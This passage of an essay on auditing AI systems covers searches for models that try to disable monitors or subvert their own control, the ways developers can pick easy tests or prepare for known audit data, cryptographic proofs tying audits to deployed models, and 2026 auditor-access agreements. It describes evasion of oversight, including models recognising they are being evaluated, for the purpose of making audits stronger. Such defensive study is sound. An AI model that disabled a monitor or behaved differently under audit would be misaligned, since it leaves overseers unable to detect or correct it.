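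Auditors can look instead for behavior that a hidden aim would likely cause. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo evaluators will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether evaluations can provoke them, whether they happen in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them.

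Attempts are observable, so a claim such as "this version tries to disable its monitor in fewer than one in 1,000 runs of these scenarios" can have all seven entries. Concluding that the model has no hidden aim requires a further argument that such an aim would have shown up in these scenarios. An auditor can partly check this by training 20 models to have hidden aims and counting how many the same search catches. Catching 18 would be better evidence of how well the search works than the number of hours it took, although planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise during training.

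| Entry | Hospital score | Chatbot | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Score program and the software that prepares its inputs | Model, instructions and filters | Every version, including internal ones |
| Two worlds | Actual outcomes; outcomes drawn from the scores | Actual answers; answers that are never dangerous | No outcome to compare |
| Class of tests | 40,960 listed tests | One written definition | Only for particular behaviors |
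| Access | Sample | Sample | Any, up to code and training records |
| Tolerance | ECE of 0.1 in each group | One in a million | None for the aim itself |
| Sample | 11,000 records per group | 3 million requests without a failure | Invented scenarios, from no known population |
| Search | Complete | Complete for the sampled requests, partial for attackers | Partial |

### Who chooses the tests?

The strongest case for this form is that somebody always chooses the tests, and the form makes that choice public. Two developers may both call their scores calibrated when one has checked four groups and the other 4,000. Which groups are checked can matter a lot. In experiments by Tax and colleagues, a method that did well on a short list of groups did much worse on groups outside it.

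The strongest objection to such a standard is that a developer can choose tests the system already passes. Suppose a developer privately checks 1,000 groups, finds that the score fails on 50, and publishes a claim that lists only the other 950. The claim is true, and the long list makes it look thorough.

Hiring an outsider doesn't necessarily prevent this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether malicious users could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, to have dangerous capabilities. METR (2025) calls the scope "intentionally narrow". OpenAI's guidelines specified which recommendations were in scope, and METR needed OpenAI's approval for the published text under a nondisclosure agreement. METR still made 17 recommendations. Other outsiders have had more freedom. OpenAI says its independent lab work is open-ended testing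 in which outside teams use their own methods, for example to assess GPT-5's capacity for deception and offensive hacking.

A standard can limit the developer's influence by requiring the developer to commit to a version before the auditor draws tests at random from a large pool. If the system fails 5% of the 10,000 tests in the pool, the chance that 100 random tests all miss these failures is only 0.6%. If it fails just ten of the 10,000, the chance is about 90%, so random drawing is likely to catch widespread failures but not rare ones. The developer also shouldn't write the pool, because adding 10,000 easy tests would halve the share of failing ones and, in the 5% case, raise the chance of missing them all from 0.6% to about 8%.

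People can also add tests later. For predictions, the audit-and-correct loop still ends after a limited number of corrections, no matter who proposes the tests or when. This assumes that the population stays the same and that there are enough fresh records to check each new test.

### When the record is wrong

Even a well-chosen class of tests compares predictions only with recorded outcomes. Suppose 20% of the patients in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in the first group but only 50% in the second, because they examine patients in that second group less often. The recorded rates are then 18% and 10%. A score that predicts 18% for the first group and 10% for the second reproduces this underdiagnosis, yet it passes every test based on the group, the score and the recorded diagnosis. A score of 20% for everyone is correct, but it differs from the second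 group's recorded rate by 0.1 and so fails at a tolerance of 0.05.

Omissions from the files cause a different problem. As Dwork and colleagues note, tests, like the predictor, have access only to what the files record about each person. If the files don't record smoking, a score can be too low for smokers and too high for everyone else without any test comparing the two groups. The files also lack outcomes for some people. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

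Richer files can supply missing features, but they can't correct a wrong outcome. The hospital needs better outcome data for that, which it could get, for instance, by examining a random sample of patients from both groups, whether or not their doctors suspected the disease. Similarly, a bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. An honest claim would at least be precise about the outcome, using "diagnosed within a year" rather than "has the disease" if diagnosis is what was recorded.

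### Tying the audit to the deployed system

An audit gives users little protection if the developer then deploys a different system. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The company wants to keep the model secret, but customers want to know that the model used on their claims is the one that passed the audit.

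The company can publish a commitment, a short string computed from the model and some random bits. The string reveals nothing about the model, and the company can't feasibly find a different model that fits it. The company then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement might be that the committed model is right on 99% of the audit data. Later, the company can attach a proof to each decision to show that the same model made it.

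All of these proofs can be valid and the certificate still misleading. The proofs cover only the audit data, so a company that knows those data in advance can prepare a model that does well on them and badly elsewhere. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that scored over 99% on the audit data but less than 30% on fresh cases from the same source. They found six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable. The problem was that the schemes certified results on a fixed dataset, and the cryptography was not at fault.

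The remedy is to use audit data that are independent of the model and its training data. If the company commits to its model before the auditor draws fresh cases, a model that is right 30% of the time has about a six in a million chance of getting ten in a row right. Luck and colleagues prove that, under such a protocol, a model that passes has the certified property on the whole population, up to a small error. The guarantee assumes that the commitments and proofs are secure, that the auditor follows the protocol, and that later cases come from the same population. The protocol also requires new data for each audit, because a company that learns much about a test set can prepare for its next use.

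*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of a large language model's answers, because proving all of them would take too much computation. It considers a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model than advertised or bills for more tokens than it used. Such cheating is profitable only if the provider does it often, so the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and demands proofs for those alone.

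Even an honest provider can't always reproduce its own output, because chips round slightly differently from run to run, and if this changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too. Guo and colleagues keep the chosen tokens fixed and measure how far the model's scores for possible next tokens are from those of an exact calculation. The distances are small and stable in honest runs, larger when the provider runs a different model, and more spread out when it uses coarser arithmetic.

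In an example by Guo and colleagues, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check recognizes only 1% of the dishonest answers. Each audited request then has a 0.001 probability of exposing the provider, so an auditor needs about 3,000 requests to catch it with 95% probability. Their prototype slows the service by only about 1%. If the provider cheated on one request in a million, the auditor would need 300 million requests for the same probability. The method also fails if the provider can tell the auditor from a customer, just as a safety test can fail if a model recognizes that it is being evaluated (evaluation awareness). Proving that the advertised model gave an answer also doesn't show that the answer was harmless.

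Proofs could also reduce the work of checking what a developer has learned, which MIT's course covers as PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. Suppose a case consists of 10,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and the outcome usually depends on whether an odd number of certain attributes are present. Nobody knows an efficient way to find those attributes from records if the rule fails 10% of the time. But if a developer names them, an auditor can confirm with a few hundred records that the rule is right about 90% of the time. Two such rules disagree on half of all cases, so the auditor also learns that any other rule of this type is right at most 60% of the time.

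A claim of indistinguishability asserts that no test in the class works, so the developer has no rule to hand over as evidence. In an interactive proof, the auditor asks a series of random questions that a developer making a false claim would almost certainly fail to answer consistently. Results from around 1990 imply that such a proof exists for the statement that no test up to a given size has an advantage above ε on a fixed set of records. The auditor's computation is fast, but the developer's may be infeasible.

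### What current rules specify

The main US commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), which leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees all this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

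The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments list areas of risk but don't specify a class of tests, a tolerance or a level of access, so an auditor could report that the controls work after spending either a week on interviews or a year on attacks.

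For now, private agreements determine auditors' access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its outside assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it plausible that the pilot meets the accord but not Altman's earlier promise.

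The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually specific, though they set no tolerance. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read the models' raw reasoning, review selected alignment evaluations and many past transcripts, and run some tests of their own. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how thoroughly it could search. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

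The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring a tolerance. Providers of high-risk systems must first define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose and then test the system against them, but the Act gives no numbers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't list the tests. The Act is more concrete about access. The European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.
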